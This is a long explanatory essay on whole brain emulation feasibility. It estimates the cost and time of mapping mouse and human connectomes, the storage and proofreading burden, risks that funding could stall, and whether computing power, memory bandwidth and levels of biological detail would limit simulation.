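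The cost per neuron has fallen faster. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that it was $16,500 for the worm, in 2025 dollars, and is roughly $100 in recent zebrafish projects. Multiplying that $100 by the number of neurons in a mammal would underestimate the current cost of mapping its brain, because mammalian neurons are much larger. There are about 300 cubic micrometres of brain for every neuron in a fly, at most 800 in a zebrafish larva, 7,000 in a mouse and 14,000 in a human. Technicians have to image all of that tissue, and proofreaders have to follow longer and more complicated branches through it.

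At the same price per unit of tissue as a $100 zebrafish neuron, a mouse neuron would cost at least $900 to scan. Schons gives a close figure for mice, more than $1,000, in *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models*. Even at $100 each, scanning the 86 billion neurons in a human brain would cost $8.6 trillion. A human scan is affordable only if the cost per neuron falls to well under a dollar.

### Can anyone map a mouse for $100 million?

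In 2023 the Wellcome Trust, a British medical charity, published *Scaling up connectomics*, a plan for mapping a whole mouse brain with electron microscopes. It recommends this as a goal for the next 10 to 15 years and estimates that proofreading might take about 100,000 person-years with the technology of the time. Asimov Press summarises the costs as $200–300 million for imaging with 20 microscopes over five years, and $7–21 billion for proofreading. The whole project would take up to 17 years. Payne's summary adds $800 million for aligning the images and tracing the neurons by computer. On these figures, proofreading makes up 86–95% of the total cost.

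Two years later, in the same Asimov Press essay, Schons wrote that a mouse brain could now be mapped in about five years for $100 million. He credited expansion microscopy, barcodes and PATHFINDER. Payne had also predicted a mouse connectome within five years, at a hundredth of the earlier cost. An essay from IFP, an American think tank, suggests a cost closer to $30 million in the near future. At $100 million, each neuron would cost about $1.40, compared with Schons's estimate of more than $1,000 today.

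These are forecasts, and some come from people who are raising money for the work. The demonstrations behind them are much smaller than a mouse brain, which has a volume of about 500 cubic millimetres:

| Method | Largest demonstration | Mouse brain is larger by | Can it trace all the wiring? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electron microscopy | 1 mm³ | 500 times | Yes, with heavy proofreading |
| PRISM barcodes | 0.01 mm³ | 50,000 times | Not yet shown for every neuron |
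| LICONN expansion | 0.001 mm³ | 500,000 times | Yes, with proofreading |
| ExA-SPIM, a fast microscope for expanded tissue | A whole mouse brain | Already there | No, far too coarse |

Nobody has shown all three of Schons's advances working together on a large sample. LICONN used an older tracing program and manual proofreading, and PATHFINDER's best results come from electron microscopy. Payne planned to increase the volume about tenfold each year. At that rate, going from 0.01 cubic millimetres to a whole mouse brain would take a little under five years, but each step could expose problems that don't appear in smaller samples.

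Even so, $100 million remains possible. PATHFINDER processes about 67,200 cubic micrometres of tissue an hour. If that means an hour of a proofreader's time, as the comparison with manual work suggests, a mouse brain needs about 7.4 million hours, or 3,700 person-years, which is 27 times less work than Wellcome's estimate. At $10 an hour, that costs $74 million, leaving only $26 million for everything else. At the labour costs implied by Wellcome's figures, between $70,000 and $210,000 a year, it costs $260–780 million. A few hundred million dollars and about a decade therefore seems a better guess than $100 million and five years, unless barcodes or better software remove the need for most of the remaining corrections.

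Two American projects that began in 2023 are attempting an intermediate step. The Harvard-led project aims to map 10 cubic millimetres of mouse hippocampus. The Allen Institute's project aims to image up to 10 cubic millimetres of other mouse circuits over five years, using two 91-beam electron microscopes. Ten cubic millimetres is about 2% of a mouse brain and ten times the largest existing sample. In September 2026, Google Research still described its work on mice as ongoing, and no whole mouse connectome existed.

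### What a human brain would take

Scanning time is easiest to compare in microscope-years. One microscope-year is a single microscope running for a year, so 1,000 microscopes working for ten years provide 10,000. The requirement is

microscope-years = brain volume × E³ ÷ volume one microscope images in a year,

where E is the expansion factor, or 1 for tissue that nobody has expanded.

The fastest electron microscope in Collins and colleagues' comparison is projected to image 0.3 cubic millimetres a month. At that rate, a human brain would take 333,333 microscope-years if the microscope never stopped. Its designers expected it to run 65% of the time, which raises the total to about 490,000.

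The forum memo from the last section estimates that scanning a human brain would take about 190,000 microscope-years with electron microscopes and 16,000 with expansion microscopy. Its author used an AI model for the estimates, so they are worth checking. At 10 nanometres per voxel, a human brain contains 1.2 × 10²¹ voxels. A 91-beam electron microscope records 100–200 million voxels a second, including stoppages, so the scan would take 190,000 to 380,000 microscope-years. The memo's electron microscope figure is correct for the faster speed.

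The memo's figure of 16,000 microscope-years is harder to defend. LICONN took 6.5 hours to image about 0.001 cubic millimetres, so a human brain would take about 900,000 microscope-years. ExA-SPIM records voxels 56 times as fast, and dividing by 56 gives the memo's figure. But ExA-SPIM's voxels are at best 1,000 nanometres wide, while LICONN's correspond to about 10 nanometres of original tissue. Matching that resolution would require expanding the brain about 100-fold or building finer optics that were just as fast. Collins and colleagues left ExA-SPIM out of their comparison because they judged it too coarse even at 24-fold expansion.

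They do reach a similar number another way. In ten days, a team led by Wang imaged mouse tissue that measured about 260 cubic millimetres after twofold expansion. The team photographed the top layer of the sample, dissolved it with ultraviolet light and photographed the next one. The images showed axons but missed some dendrites (the branches that receive signals) and synapses. Expanding the tissue 4.5-fold should be enough to show the missing parts. If the same microscope worked equally fast on tissue expanded that much, imaging a human brain would take 11,363 microscope-years. Nobody has yet tried that combination.

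The table uses these estimates to show the equipment needed for a ten-year scan. The costs cover only the microscopes, at recent prices. The price of the 91-beam machine is a guess based on a 61-beam version that cost $4 million.

| Method | Microscope-years | Microscopes for ten years | Purchase price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fastest single-beam electron microscope, 65% running time | 490,000 | 49,000 | $24 billion |
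| 91-beam electron microscope | 190,000–380,000 | 19,000–38,000 | $76–152 billion |
| Wang's microscope with 4.5-fold expansion (untested) | 11,363 | 1,136 | $340 million |
| ExA-SPIM speed at LICONN's level of detail (not yet possible) | 16,000 | 1,600 | $280–400 million |

Electron microscopes are also getting faster. A system from 2020 imaged about 0.028 cubic millimetres a month per microscope, and the fastest design from 2024 should manage about 0.2 with normal stoppages. That is a doubling roughly every 17 months, though the later speed is a projection. At that rate, after about eight more years of progress, imaging a human brain would take 10,000 microscope-years. The pace probably won't last that long, but the gap is small enough that imaging speed seems unlikely to block progress permanently.

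Storing the images is expensive but possible. With 18-nanometre voxels and one byte per voxel, images of a whole human brain take up 206 exabytes, or 206 million terabytes. Collins and colleagues estimate that the hard disks would cost $2.3 billion. With 10-nanometre voxels and two bytes per voxel, the total is 2.4 zettabytes, which would cost about $26 billion at the same price per byte and is 15% of the world's estimated storage capacity in 2025. A recent compression method shrinks electron microscope images up to 128-fold without making them noticeably harder to trace. At 128-fold compression, the larger dataset would take up about 19 exabytes and cost about $200 million to store.

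Proofreading is much further from ready. At PATHFINDER's speed, proofreading a human brain would take about 18 billion hours, or nine million person-years. Even at $10 an hour, that is $180 billion. For 1,000 people to finish in ten years, software would have to cut the work by another factor of 900. PATHFINDER's 84-fold gain shows that improvements can come in large jumps, and each proofread neuron provides training data for the next program. But the software has more chances to make mistakes on longer axons, so the work could grow faster than brain volume.

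X-rays may eventually avoid much of the slicing. A group of laboratories called SYNAPSE already images brain tissue at a cubic millimetre a minute, fast enough for one machine to cover a human brain in a little over two years, but its 300-nanometre resolution is too coarse to show synapses. Other researchers have resolved single synapses with X-rays, but only in tiny samples. Collins and colleagues recommend exploring X-ray imaging before anyone spends heavily on mapping a human brain. They think expansion microscopy might make such a map feasible in about 25 to 50 years, and they expect electron microscopy to take far longer.

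### Could the work simply stop?

The best argument that progress in brain scanning might halt is based on the small size of the brain emulation field, much more than on the physics of microscopes. Zanichelli and colleagues doubt that the field has more than 5,000 people, even counting overlapping fields. Schons estimates that the world spent about $8 billion on basic neuroscience in ten years, excluding medical research. If a few laboratories closed, some of the necessary skills could disappear.

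Much of the money also comes from governments. In 2023 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) started a $150 million programme to develop ways of mapping whole brains, including $33 million for the Harvard-led hippocampus project. Changes in the agency's priorities seem to have affected that project in early 2025, although the technical work continued without NIH support. American public money also helped to pay for the Harvard and Princeton fly map. In Britain, the record of a public grant, UKRI's *Scaling up connectomics at the MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology*, describes work leading to "the mouse and beyond". Governments still fund the field, but a few decisions by a few agencies could slow it for years.

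It is also unclear who would pay for a human scan. Medical funders have good reasons to want a mouse map because researchers can compare healthy and diseased mice and test what they find. Wellcome recommends adding maps of many smaller pieces of mouse brain, which would serve the same purpose. A human brain has 2,400 times the volume of a mouse's, and a human map would describe a single dead person. Zanichelli and colleagues think a working mouse emulation would probably trigger massive investment in a human one. That investment may never come if the mouse map doesn't lead to a convincing model.

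Chemistry is a weaker reason to expect a halt. Expanding and staining a sample takes four to five days, but laboratories can process many samples at once. If technicians cut a human brain into 1.2 million one-millimetre cubes and processed them over ten years, they would start about 330 cubes a day and, at five days each, have about 1,600 in progress at any time. Current methods work best on slices 50 to 70 micrometres thick, which would raise the number in progress to about 27,000. Processing that many would require a factory but not a new kind of chemistry. More rounds of staining would increase the work proportionally.

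The usual reply is that running out of money is different from reaching a technical limit. The necessary physics already works, since several kinds of microscope can show synapses, and a preserved brain can be stored until scanning is funded. On this view, a lack of funding shows only that people have chosen not to scan a brain, and such a choice is one of Chalmers's defeaters.

This is a good answer to the claim that a human scan is impossible, but it does not support a particular date. Nobody can scan a human brain yet, and someone has to pay to develop the capacity. Other industries will keep improving computers, storage and image recognition even without neuroscience grants, but hardly anyone else needs a way to cut an expanded brain into blocks without losing fibres. A funding halt would therefore stop progress on the steps that other industries are least likely to improve.

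A halt of that kind is quite plausible, especially after a disappointing mouse project, and could easily delay a human scan by decades. It is much less likely to be permanent. By Schons's figures, the Human Genome Project cost about $8 billion and Apollo about $300 billion in today's money. If proofreading becomes nearly automatic and expansion works on large blocks, a human scan could cost about as much as the genome project, and one government or a few very rich people could restart the work. A technical halt would require an obstacle that more microscopes, more time and better software cannot overcome, and there is no sign of one in the scanning record so far.

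## Will computing power stop growing before it suffices?

Computing power could stop growing even though, unlike brain scanning, it does not depend on neuroscience grants. Many people think it already has because they have heard that Moore's law is dead. Whether they are right depends on which trend they mean.

### Four trends called Moore's law

In 1965 Gordon Moore, who went on to co-found Intel, noticed that the number of components on a chip was doubling every year. He later revised this to every two years. People now use "Moore's law" to refer to at least four trends.

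Transistor density is the measure closest to what Gordon Moore described, and its growth has slowed. Nvidia's A100 chip of 2020 has 54 billion transistors on one piece of silicon. Each half of the company's Blackwell chip of 2024 has 104 billion on about the same area, so density took about four years to double.

A chip's clock speed, the number of steps it takes each second, has hardly risen since the mid-2000s because faster chips overheated. But chips now do much more in each step. Zanichelli and colleagues report that peak arithmetic speed has roughly tripled every two years over the past two decades. Some of that gain comes from using less precise numbers.

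Computing per dollar is harder to track, but two government supercomputers give a rough idea. Japan's Earth Simulator could do 41 trillion arithmetic operations a second in 2004. Twenty years later, the American El Capitan reached 1.74 exaflops (1.74 × 10¹⁸ operations a second). Both machines cost hundreds of millions of dollars, so the amount of arithmetic a dollar bought grew about 40,000-fold, doubling every 16 months. A comparison of two machines can't show whether the pace slowed towards the end.

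Total installed computing is still growing very fast because companies keep buying more chips. In October 2026, the research group Epoch AI estimated in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that quarterly additions have grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* gives the total for January 2026, using Nvidia's 2022 H100 chip as the unit. Epoch AI found that the record capacity of a single site has grown even faster, doubling every seven months since August 2024. The largest known site in mid-2026 matched about 700,000 H100s.

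An emulation has to run on one machine whose parts exchange messages at least hundreds of times per second of brain activity, so millions of chips scattered around the world are of little use. The relevant limit is the largest connected machine somebody will pay for, which depends on computing power per dollar and the budget. Transistor density matters only because denser chips tend to be cheaper and use less power. The world's total installed computing power is useful mainly as evidence that factories can make the chips.

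All of these figures count arithmetic, though, and arithmetic is not what brain simulations run short of.

### Why arithmetic is rarely the limit

The simplest models that include every neuron use point neurons, each of which is a single unit that sums its inputs and fires at a threshold. In *Fast and Flexible Spiking Network Simulations on Massively Distributed On-Chip Memory Accelerators*, Schöfmann, Finkbeiner and colleagues (2026) describe the cycle that most such simulations repeat:

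1. Each chip moves its own neurons forward by a small time step, often 0.1 or 1 millisecond, and notes which ones fired.
2. It packs the names of those neurons into a list.
3. It sends the list to the chips that hold the receiving neurons.
4. Each receiving chip looks up the synapses of every neuron on the list and adds their strengths to the neurons they feed.

Only the first step involves much arithmetic, and in their tests it took the least time. The rest is mostly moving data.

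Suppose a human brain has 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses. Eight bytes are enough to record a synapse's strength, its delay and the neuron it feeds, so the synapses take up 800 terabytes. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of fast memory, so just storing the synapses would take 10,000 H100s. El Capitan has 5,400 terabytes of such memory, enough even for Bostrom's older estimate of 500 trillion synapses.

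Now suppose that the neurons fire seven times a second on average. Every second, the machine has to deliver 700 trillion signals to synapses and read eight bytes for each, a total of 5.6 petabytes. LineShine, a Chinese machine that tops the world rankings according to Scientific American's *China's LineShine supercomputer tops global rankings*, can read about 180 petabytes a second from its fast memory. That is about 32 times the required rate, but memory reaches its full speed only when it reads long consecutive stretches, and the synapses that have to be read at any moment are scattered throughout it.

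In *Digital Twin Brain*, Lu, Zeng and colleagues (2023) ran into this problem with 14,012 graphics chips (GPUs). Their model of the human brain took 65 seconds to simulate one second of activity at seven spikes per neuron. At that pace, the GPUs fetched synapse data at less than 0.2% of their memory's theoretical speed. Memory capacity also limited the model to 47.8 trillion synapses, about half the number in the example above, because the GPUs had 224 terabytes in total.

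The links between chips are also a problem. If every signal crossed the network as a separate four-byte message, the 700 trillion signals would add up to 2.8 petabytes a second. The part of LineShine described below can carry about 3.7 petabytes a second, but only in packets of several thousand bytes. *CerebroSim* (Feng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) reports that messages in a whole-brain run on LineShine averaged 357 bytes, and estimates that messages of that size would use about 4.4% of a link's capacity. If the whole network ran at 4.4% of its capacity, the simulation would be at least 17 times slower than real time.

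Programmers can reduce this traffic. Neurons connect mostly to their neighbours, so Lu and colleagues put strongly connected groups on the same GPU. CerebroSim bundles messages heading the same way and uses the natural delays between brain regions to send some of them early. This made the program 59% to 262% faster than a version using standard communication software.

Memory and links have also improved more slowly than arithmetic. The growth rates below come from Zanichelli and colleagues.

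| Part of the machine | Growth every two years | Doubling time | Time to improve tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak arithmetic | 3.0 times | 1.3 years | 4 years |
| Memory speed | 1.6 times | 2.9 years | 10 years |
| Links between chips | 1.4 times | 4.1 years | 14 years |

A forecaster who extends the trend in arithmetic speed will therefore predict too early a date if the links or memory size are the bottleneck. El Capitan has 42,000 times the arithmetic speed of the Earth Simulator but only 540 times the memory, which means memory doubled every 2.2 years.

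Adding chips helps much more with simulating larger models than with running simulations faster. When Feng and colleagues enlarged both the model and the machine 128-fold, the main part of the simulation kept 91% of its efficiency. But when more chips share a fixed amount of work, they spend more of their time waiting for each other. Schöfmann and colleagues ran a small piece of cortex 22.7 times faster than real time on four chips, but at most 15.6 times faster on eight.

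### The largest simulations so far

The biggest detailed simulation of a mammal's cortex ran in 2025 on Fugaku, a Japanese supercomputer. Researchers in Japan and at the Allen Institute modelled nearly 10 million mouse neurons joined by 26 billion synapses. Their compartment model divided each neuron into hundreds of electrically connected pieces. Simulating one second of activity took at most 32 seconds. Anton Arkhipov of the Allen Institute told GeekWire that much smaller simulations at this level of detail are often thousands of times slower than real time. He thinks a macaque brain would also fit on Fugaku. It has 6 billion neurons, a fourteenth as many as a human brain.

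Other teams have simulated larger networks by using simpler neurons. Golosio, Tiddia and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Construction of Spiking Neural Networks using up to thousands of GPUs*, simulated 230 million point neurons with 2.59 trillion synapses on 1,024 GPUs. They also simulated 32 vision-related areas of macaque cortex, using a small patch to represent each area. In 2026, CerebroSim reached 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses, using 18,432 of the 22,680 nodes (separate computers) that make up the LineShine machine.

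| Simulation | Neurons | Synapses | Neuron model | Machine | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Piece of cortex (Schöfmann and colleagues) | 77,000 | 300 million | Point | 4 Graphcore chips | 22.7 times faster than real time |
| Macaque visual areas (Golosio and colleagues) | 4.1 million | 24 billion | Point | 32 GPUs | About 15 times slower |
| Mouse cortex on Fugaku | Nearly 10 million | 26 billion | Hundreds of compartments | About 150,000 nodes | Up to 32 times slower |
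| Digital Twin Brain (Lu and colleagues) | 86 billion | 47.8 trillion | Point | 14,012 GPUs | 65 to 119 times slower, depending on firing rate |
| CerebroSim (Feng and colleagues) | 86 billion | 100 trillion | Point | 18,432 nodes | Not given |

CerebroSim sustained 24.44 petaflops (thousandths of an exaflop), about 1% of its nodes' peak. Feng and colleagues report an estimated 7.31 petaflops for the mouse simulation, less than 2% of Fugaku's peak. Even the compartment model left most of the arithmetic units idle.

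News reports sometimes overstate what simulations have achieved. In *Scientists Preparing to Simulate Human Brain on Supercomputer*, Tangermann writes that a team had shown that JUPITER, a new European machine, could run a network matching the human cortex. The figures he gives, 20 billion neurons and 100 trillion connections, match an extrapolation by Golosio and colleagues, whose largest actual run had about 1% as many neurons.

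None of these simulations used wiring measured synapse by synapse, because no such map of a mammal's brain exists. SciTechDaily reports that the mouse model has 86 regions and draws on an atlas of cell types and an atlas of connections. The human models start from MRI scans. In Lu and colleagues' version, the scans divide the brain into cubes three millimetres wide, and a typical cube of cortex contains more than 800,000 neurons. The scans provide an estimate of how strongly one cube connects to another, and the program picks the individual synapses at random. Tangermann quotes the physicist Thomas Nowotny, who objects that a simulation can match the brain's size without simulating the brain.

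Random wiring also saves memory, but an emulation couldn't use it. CerebroSim generates its synapses with a random-number generator, so it can recreate them whenever a neuron fires instead of storing them. In a test on a small part of the brain, this and a more compact index cut memory use to 21.8% of the original. Nobody can regenerate a real person's synapses from a formula, so an emulation would have to store all of them. The method also requires synapses that never change, so it wouldn't work for an emulation, which has to learn. Feng and colleagues left out such changes, called plasticity, because they judged that there was too little evidence to set the rules for a whole brain. The mouse model also lacks plasticity, and Arkhipov lists neuromodulators (chemicals that change how neurons respond) and detailed sensory input as two more gaps.

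It is unclear whether a simulation would run faster or slower with wiring measured from a real brain. Golosio and colleagues expect realistic cortex to be easier to simulate than a fully random network because many of its connections are short. But Lu and colleagues found that their brain-like network ran much slower than an artificial one in which each cube connected to only two neighbours. Simulating the very busy regions of real brains also overloads some chips while others wait.

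Still, the human-scale runs show that existing machines can hold and update a network of point neurons as large as a human brain. Storing every synapse individually should also be possible, since the 800 terabytes required would fit well within El Capitan's memory. Learning would need more memory, perhaps several times as much, to track each synapse's recent history. If each H100 equivalent in the largest AI data centre had an H100's 80 gigabytes, the centre would have at least 56 petabytes of fast memory, 70 times the 800 terabytes.

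Speed is the weak point. At 65 times slower than real time, an hour-long conversation would take almost three days. If the emulation has no memories and somebody has to bring it up, eighteen years of childhood would take 1,170 years.

Closing a 65-fold gap takes about six doublings. At the historical pace, those would take 18 years if memory speed is the bottleneck and 25 if the links are, so a machine like Lu and colleagues' would reach real-time speed between 2041 and 2048. Hardly anyone expects a usable human scan before then, so the wait might not delay an emulation. Better software or specialised chips could shorten the wait.

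### What could stop the growth?

If point neurons are detailed enough, computers are already big enough to run an emulation, and a halt in the growth of computing power could only keep it slow. If an emulation needs far more detail, a halt in the next few years would be a serious obstacle.

**Miniaturisation.** Silicon atoms are about a fifth of a nanometre across, so engineers cannot keep halving the size of transistors for many more decades. But the human-scale simulations ran on chips that already exist, so this limit would mostly hinder attempts to reach real time. Schöfmann and colleagues got their speed by keeping every synapse in on-chip memory, which is fast but small. They needed at least four chips to hold 300 million synapses, so 100 trillion would take about 1.3 million chips. If on-chip memory stopped getting denser, this route to real time would stay extremely expensive.

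A stall in the links between chips would be worse, because a project can get more memory by buying extra chips, but at some point extra chips make the machine slower. If the links stopped improving now, a real-time emulation would depend on better ways of arranging neurons so that fewer signals have to travel between chips. That may well be enough, because most wiring is local, but nobody has demonstrated it at human scale. This is the strongest version of the objection for point neurons, though such a stall would be more likely to slow the emulation than to prevent it.

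Electricity supply will prevent total computing from growing at its present rate for long. The Decoder reports that AI chips drew over 10 gigawatts in January 2026, and the world generates roughly 3,500 gigawatts of electricity on average. If installed computing doubled every nine months and chips became no more efficient, AI would use all of that electricity in a little over six years. More efficient chips will delay this, but growth has to slow a great deal, probably within a decade or two.

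Schöfmann and colleagues measured about 13 billionths of a joule for each signal delivered to a synapse. At that rate, delivering 700 trillion signals a second for a single emulation would take about 9 megawatts. The true figure would be higher, because signals in a whole-brain emulation would travel further and the measurement covers only the chips. But according to Epoch AI, the largest known AI data centre has about 1.1 gigawatts of power, which would be enough even if each signal took a hundred times as much energy.

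Physics also sets a minimum energy for erasing information. Under Landauer's principle, erasing one bit at temperature T releases at least kT ln 2 of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant. At room temperature, this is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. If delivering one signal meant erasing a thousand bits, emulating the whole brain at the Landauer limit would take about 2 milliwatts, which is more than four billion times less than 9 megawatts. The limit therefore doesn't rule out an emulation built from point neurons, though engineers will probably run into practical limits long before reaching it.

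The boom in AI computing depends on enormous spending, and a loss of financing could end it. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reported in June 2026 that capital spending by the five largest cloud companies was on track to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter. Companies can't spend that much indefinitely without borrowing or raising money elsewhere. If investors became unwilling to provide that money, orders for new chips could collapse and the development of better ones would slow down.

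However, the chips that companies had already bought would still work, and would probably become cheaper. The largest data centre cost about $35 billion, or $50,000 per H100 equivalent. At that price, the 10,000 H100s needed to hold the synapses would cost about $500 million, which is within the budgets Sandberg assumed and less than a typical top supercomputer costs. Governments have paid for such machines for decades without an AI boom. Because chips wear out, a bust could eventually put a machine of this size out of reach, but only if it were deep enough to close chip factories for many years.

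**Legal limits.** A law could take away computing power that already exists, which none of the other three limits could do directly. If governments agreed to stop an AI race by banning any cluster with more computing power than a few thousand H100s, the largest legal cluster could not hold 100 trillion synapses in its fast memory. A human brain scan is probably decades away, so such a ban could easily come first.

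A limit on AI training runs would not affect a brain simulation, and a limit on AI chips might not cover a machine like LineShine, which uses general-purpose processors. CerebroSim's whole-brain model needed at least 4,608 of LineShine's nodes, about a fifth of the machine. To block an emulation, governments would have to restrict scientific supercomputers as well, or ban emulation by name, and keep the restriction in force for as long as anyone wanted to attempt one. Such a restriction would be one of Chalmers's defeaters.

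## How much more computing does each level of biological detail need?

Existing supercomputers can hold a network of point neurons as large as a human brain. A sceptic who expects a lack of computing power to delay emulation therefore has to argue that point neurons are too simple. Point neurons certainly leave out a great deal of biological detail. The dispute is over how much of that detail a model can replace with a few summary numbers, and how much computing the rest would take.

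### The roadmap's levels

Sandberg and Bostrom sort brain models into eleven levels, adapted from a list that John Fiala presented at the 2007 workshop. Higher numbers mean finer detail. The table gives their figures for emulating a human brain in real time. FLOP/s stands for floating-point operations per second, and each operation is one addition or multiplication.

| Level | What the model tracks | FLOP/s | Storage in terabytes |
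|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Average activity of groups of neurons | 10¹⁵ | 50 |
| 4 | Firing of each neuron and state of each synapse (point neurons) | 10¹⁸ | 8,000 |
| 5 | Voltages, currents and ion channels in each compartment of each neuron | 10²² | 10,000 |
| 6 | Also concentrations of neurotransmitters and other small molecules | 10²⁵ | 1 million |
| 7 | Also protein concentrations and gene activity | 10²⁶ | 10 million |
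| 8 | Also how proteins have joined into complexes | 10²⁷ | 100 million |
| 9 | Also where in the cell those complexes are | 10³⁰ | 1 billion |
| 10 | Position and speed of every molecule | 10⁴³ | 3.1 × 10¹⁴ |

Levels 1 and 2 describe whole brain regions and level 11 describes quantum interactions. The roadmap has no computing figures for those three.

Each FLOP/s figure is the number of things to track, times the operations needed to update each one, times the updates per second. A level 5 model has 10¹⁵ compartments, each needing 1,000 operations per update and 10,000 updates per second, which gives 10²² FLOP/s. Much of the growth at the finest levels comes from shorter time steps. A level 8 model updates 10,000 times per simulated second, a level 9 model a million times, and a level 10 model 10¹⁵ times.

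The inputs for level 4 include a quadrillion synapses, so they multiply to 10¹⁹, ten times the figure in the table. With the 100 trillion synapses that recent simulations use, the table's figure of 10¹⁸ is right.

Zanichelli and colleagues quote the roadmap's range as 10¹⁵ to 10³⁰ FLOP/s, which covers levels 3 to 9 and leaves out single molecules. They also quote a storage range that ends at 1.12 × 10²⁸ bits, a figure from a line in the roadmap's appendix that seems to contain an error. Storing 14 bytes for each of 10,000 compartments per neuron, across a hundred billion neurons, takes 1.12 × 10¹⁷ bits, or 14,000 terabytes, which is close to the figure for level 5.

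Sandberg and Bostrom informally polled the workshop, and the consensus was that emulation would need a level of detail between 4 and 6. Two participants were more hopeful about coarser models. Two others thought the first emulations might need some elements from levels 8 or 9, although later ones could run mostly on levels 4 and 5. Fiala thought level 4 was the minimum for capturing an individual brain, but that fully accounting for what ion channels and proteins contribute would probably take level 6 or finer.

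The poll is weak evidence. The roadmap lists 13 participants by name, several of whom were philosophers or economists, and people who attend a workshop on brain emulation probably find it more feasible than most neuroscientists do. Even if the participants were right, level 6 needs ten million times as much computing as level 4.

### An estimate by hand

A rough estimate for point neurons takes one line:

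FLOP/s = synapses × firing rate × operations per signal + neurons × operations per neuron per second.

If 100 trillion synapses each receive seven spikes a second, and each spike takes ten operations to process, simulating the signals takes 7 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the simplest spiking neuron takes 4 to 40 operations per millisecond. At the high end, 86 billion neurons add about 3 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, for a total of roughly 10¹⁶.

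That is a hundred times less than the roadmap's figure for level 4, mainly because the roadmap counts a thousand updates a second for every synapse, while the hand estimate counts computation at a synapse only when a signal arrives.

Compartments multiply the neurons' share of the cost. The standard equations for ion channels, named after Hodgkin and Huxley, take from a few hundred to well over a thousand operations per millisecond. At 1,000 per compartment, the totals are:

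| Compartments per neuron | FLOP/s for a human brain |
|---|---|
| 5 | 4 × 10¹⁷ |
| 300 | 3 × 10¹⁹ |
| 10,000 (the roadmap's assumption) | 9 × 10²⁰ |

The last figure is about a tenth of the roadmap's 10²² because the roadmap counts 1,000 operations per tenth of a millisecond, although its own note gives 1,000 per millisecond.

In theory, the El Capitan supercomputer could run the five-compartment version at four times real-time speed. Zanichelli and colleagues write that two to five compartments are thought to be enough in many situations, but that highly detailed models might need hundreds. Going from 5 compartments to 10,000 takes 2,000 times as much computing, or about 22 years of progress if computing doubles every two years. So "level 5" is too loose a description to predict when an emulation will be possible.

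Adding more kinds of cell requires much less extra computing than adding finer detail. The brain has about 85 billion non-neuronal cells, roughly one for each neuron, so modelling them all with the same amount of computing per cell would only double the total.

### Why fine detail might average out

Proponents of brain emulation hope that the brain has scale separation at one of these levels, so that a model could leave out the details below it. Sandberg and Bostrom give the example of a laser, whose beam physicists can predict accurately without following its atoms. They think the brain might have a cut-off at the synapse, where a simple rule could replace the chemistry, or between single molecules and concentrations. They consider it less likely that a model could use small columns of cortical neurons as its basic units.

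One reason to expect scale separation is that random fluctuations in a group of molecules become smaller relative to the average as the group grows. Suppose a patch of membrane has n ion channels, each open at random half the time. The number open at any moment typically differs from the average by about 1/√n of that average, or 10% for a hundred channels and 1% for ten thousand. A model can then track the average and, where n is small, add random noise of the right size.

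Brains also work reliably with unreliable parts. A spike that reaches a synapse sometimes fails to release any neurotransmitter. In *Single Biological Neurons as Temporally Precise Spatio-Temporal Pattern Recognizers*, Beniaguev (2023) reports that connected cells of one common cortical type join at about three to eight synapses. The usual explanation is that the extra contacts make up for the failures, although he argues that they also help the neuron recognise patterns in time. Heat constantly jostles every molecule in a brain, yet people recognise the same faces from one day to the next, so such stable behaviour can hardly depend on the exact position of any one molecule.

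Synapses don't seem to store much information either. Sandberg and Bostrom collected estimates ranging from a quarter of a bit to five bits per synapse, and five bits can distinguish only 32 values. If these estimates are right, the many molecules in a synapse are mostly redundant for storage.

The noise argument applies only to fluctuations that come and go. A chemical change that lasts for days is not noise, so the possibility of memory inside cells needs separate treatment. The argument also doesn't justify ignoring every error in a model. In 2009, after IBM researchers claimed to have simulated a cortex on the scale of a cat's, a blog post in The New Atlantis objected that small errors in modelling each neuron might add up to wildly different behaviour instead of cancelling out.

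Whether errors add up depends on their kind. If 10,000 inputs each carry an independent random error of size e, the total error is typically about 100e, because random errors partly cancel. If the model is biased by e in the same direction for every input, the total is 10,000e. Brains have evolved to cope with their own random noise but not with a modeller's biases, which modellers would have to find by comparing the model with recordings of real tissue.

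### Does evolution keep levels separate?

Engineers design computers with cleanly separated levels, so the same program can run on quite different processors. The brain evolved, and natural selection can preserve a quirk of some protein if it happens to improve a circuit. Later generations may come to depend on that quirk, and a model that averaged it away would then get the circuit wrong.

Beniaguev agrees that a designer who ignores the boundaries between levels can always make a more efficient device, because fewer constraints apply. But he thinks that keeping the levels separate helps over time. When a better manufacturing process arrived, chip designers who had exploited the peculiarities of the old one lost their advantage, while those who had kept the levels separate benefited automatically. Similarly, one mechanism translates any DNA sequence into a protein, so a species can acquire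 a new protein without rebuilding its cells. Lineages with separable parts may therefore adapt faster and displace others.

He describes these ideas as loosely grounded intuitions, and they don't show that any particular boundary exists. The best candidate for one is probably the spike, because most of what happens inside a neuron can affect distant cells only by changing when the neuron fires. There are exceptions, such as neurons that release slow-acting chemicals into the surrounding fluid, but a model that predicts the spikes correctly captures most of what other neurons receive.

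### How complicated is one neuron?

Beniaguev, Segev and London tested how far a neuron's electrical detail can be compressed. They started with a simulation that uses thousands of equations to model a large pyramidal cell from rat cortex. They fed it random inputs for about 200 hours of simulated time. Then they trained artificial neural networks to predict, from the inputs alone, the cell's voltage and the millisecond at which it would fire.

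The first network that met the standard had seven layers with 128 channels each and used the previous 153 milliseconds of input. It explained 94.6% of the variation in voltage. On a measure of spike prediction called AUC, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.9911. For comparison, a network with a single hidden unit was enough to imitate a point neuron.

Most of the extra complexity came from NMDA receptors, which let through more current when the nearby membrane is already excited. Synapses on the same branch therefore influence one another. When the researchers removed these receptors from the simulation, a network with one hidden layer did just as well.

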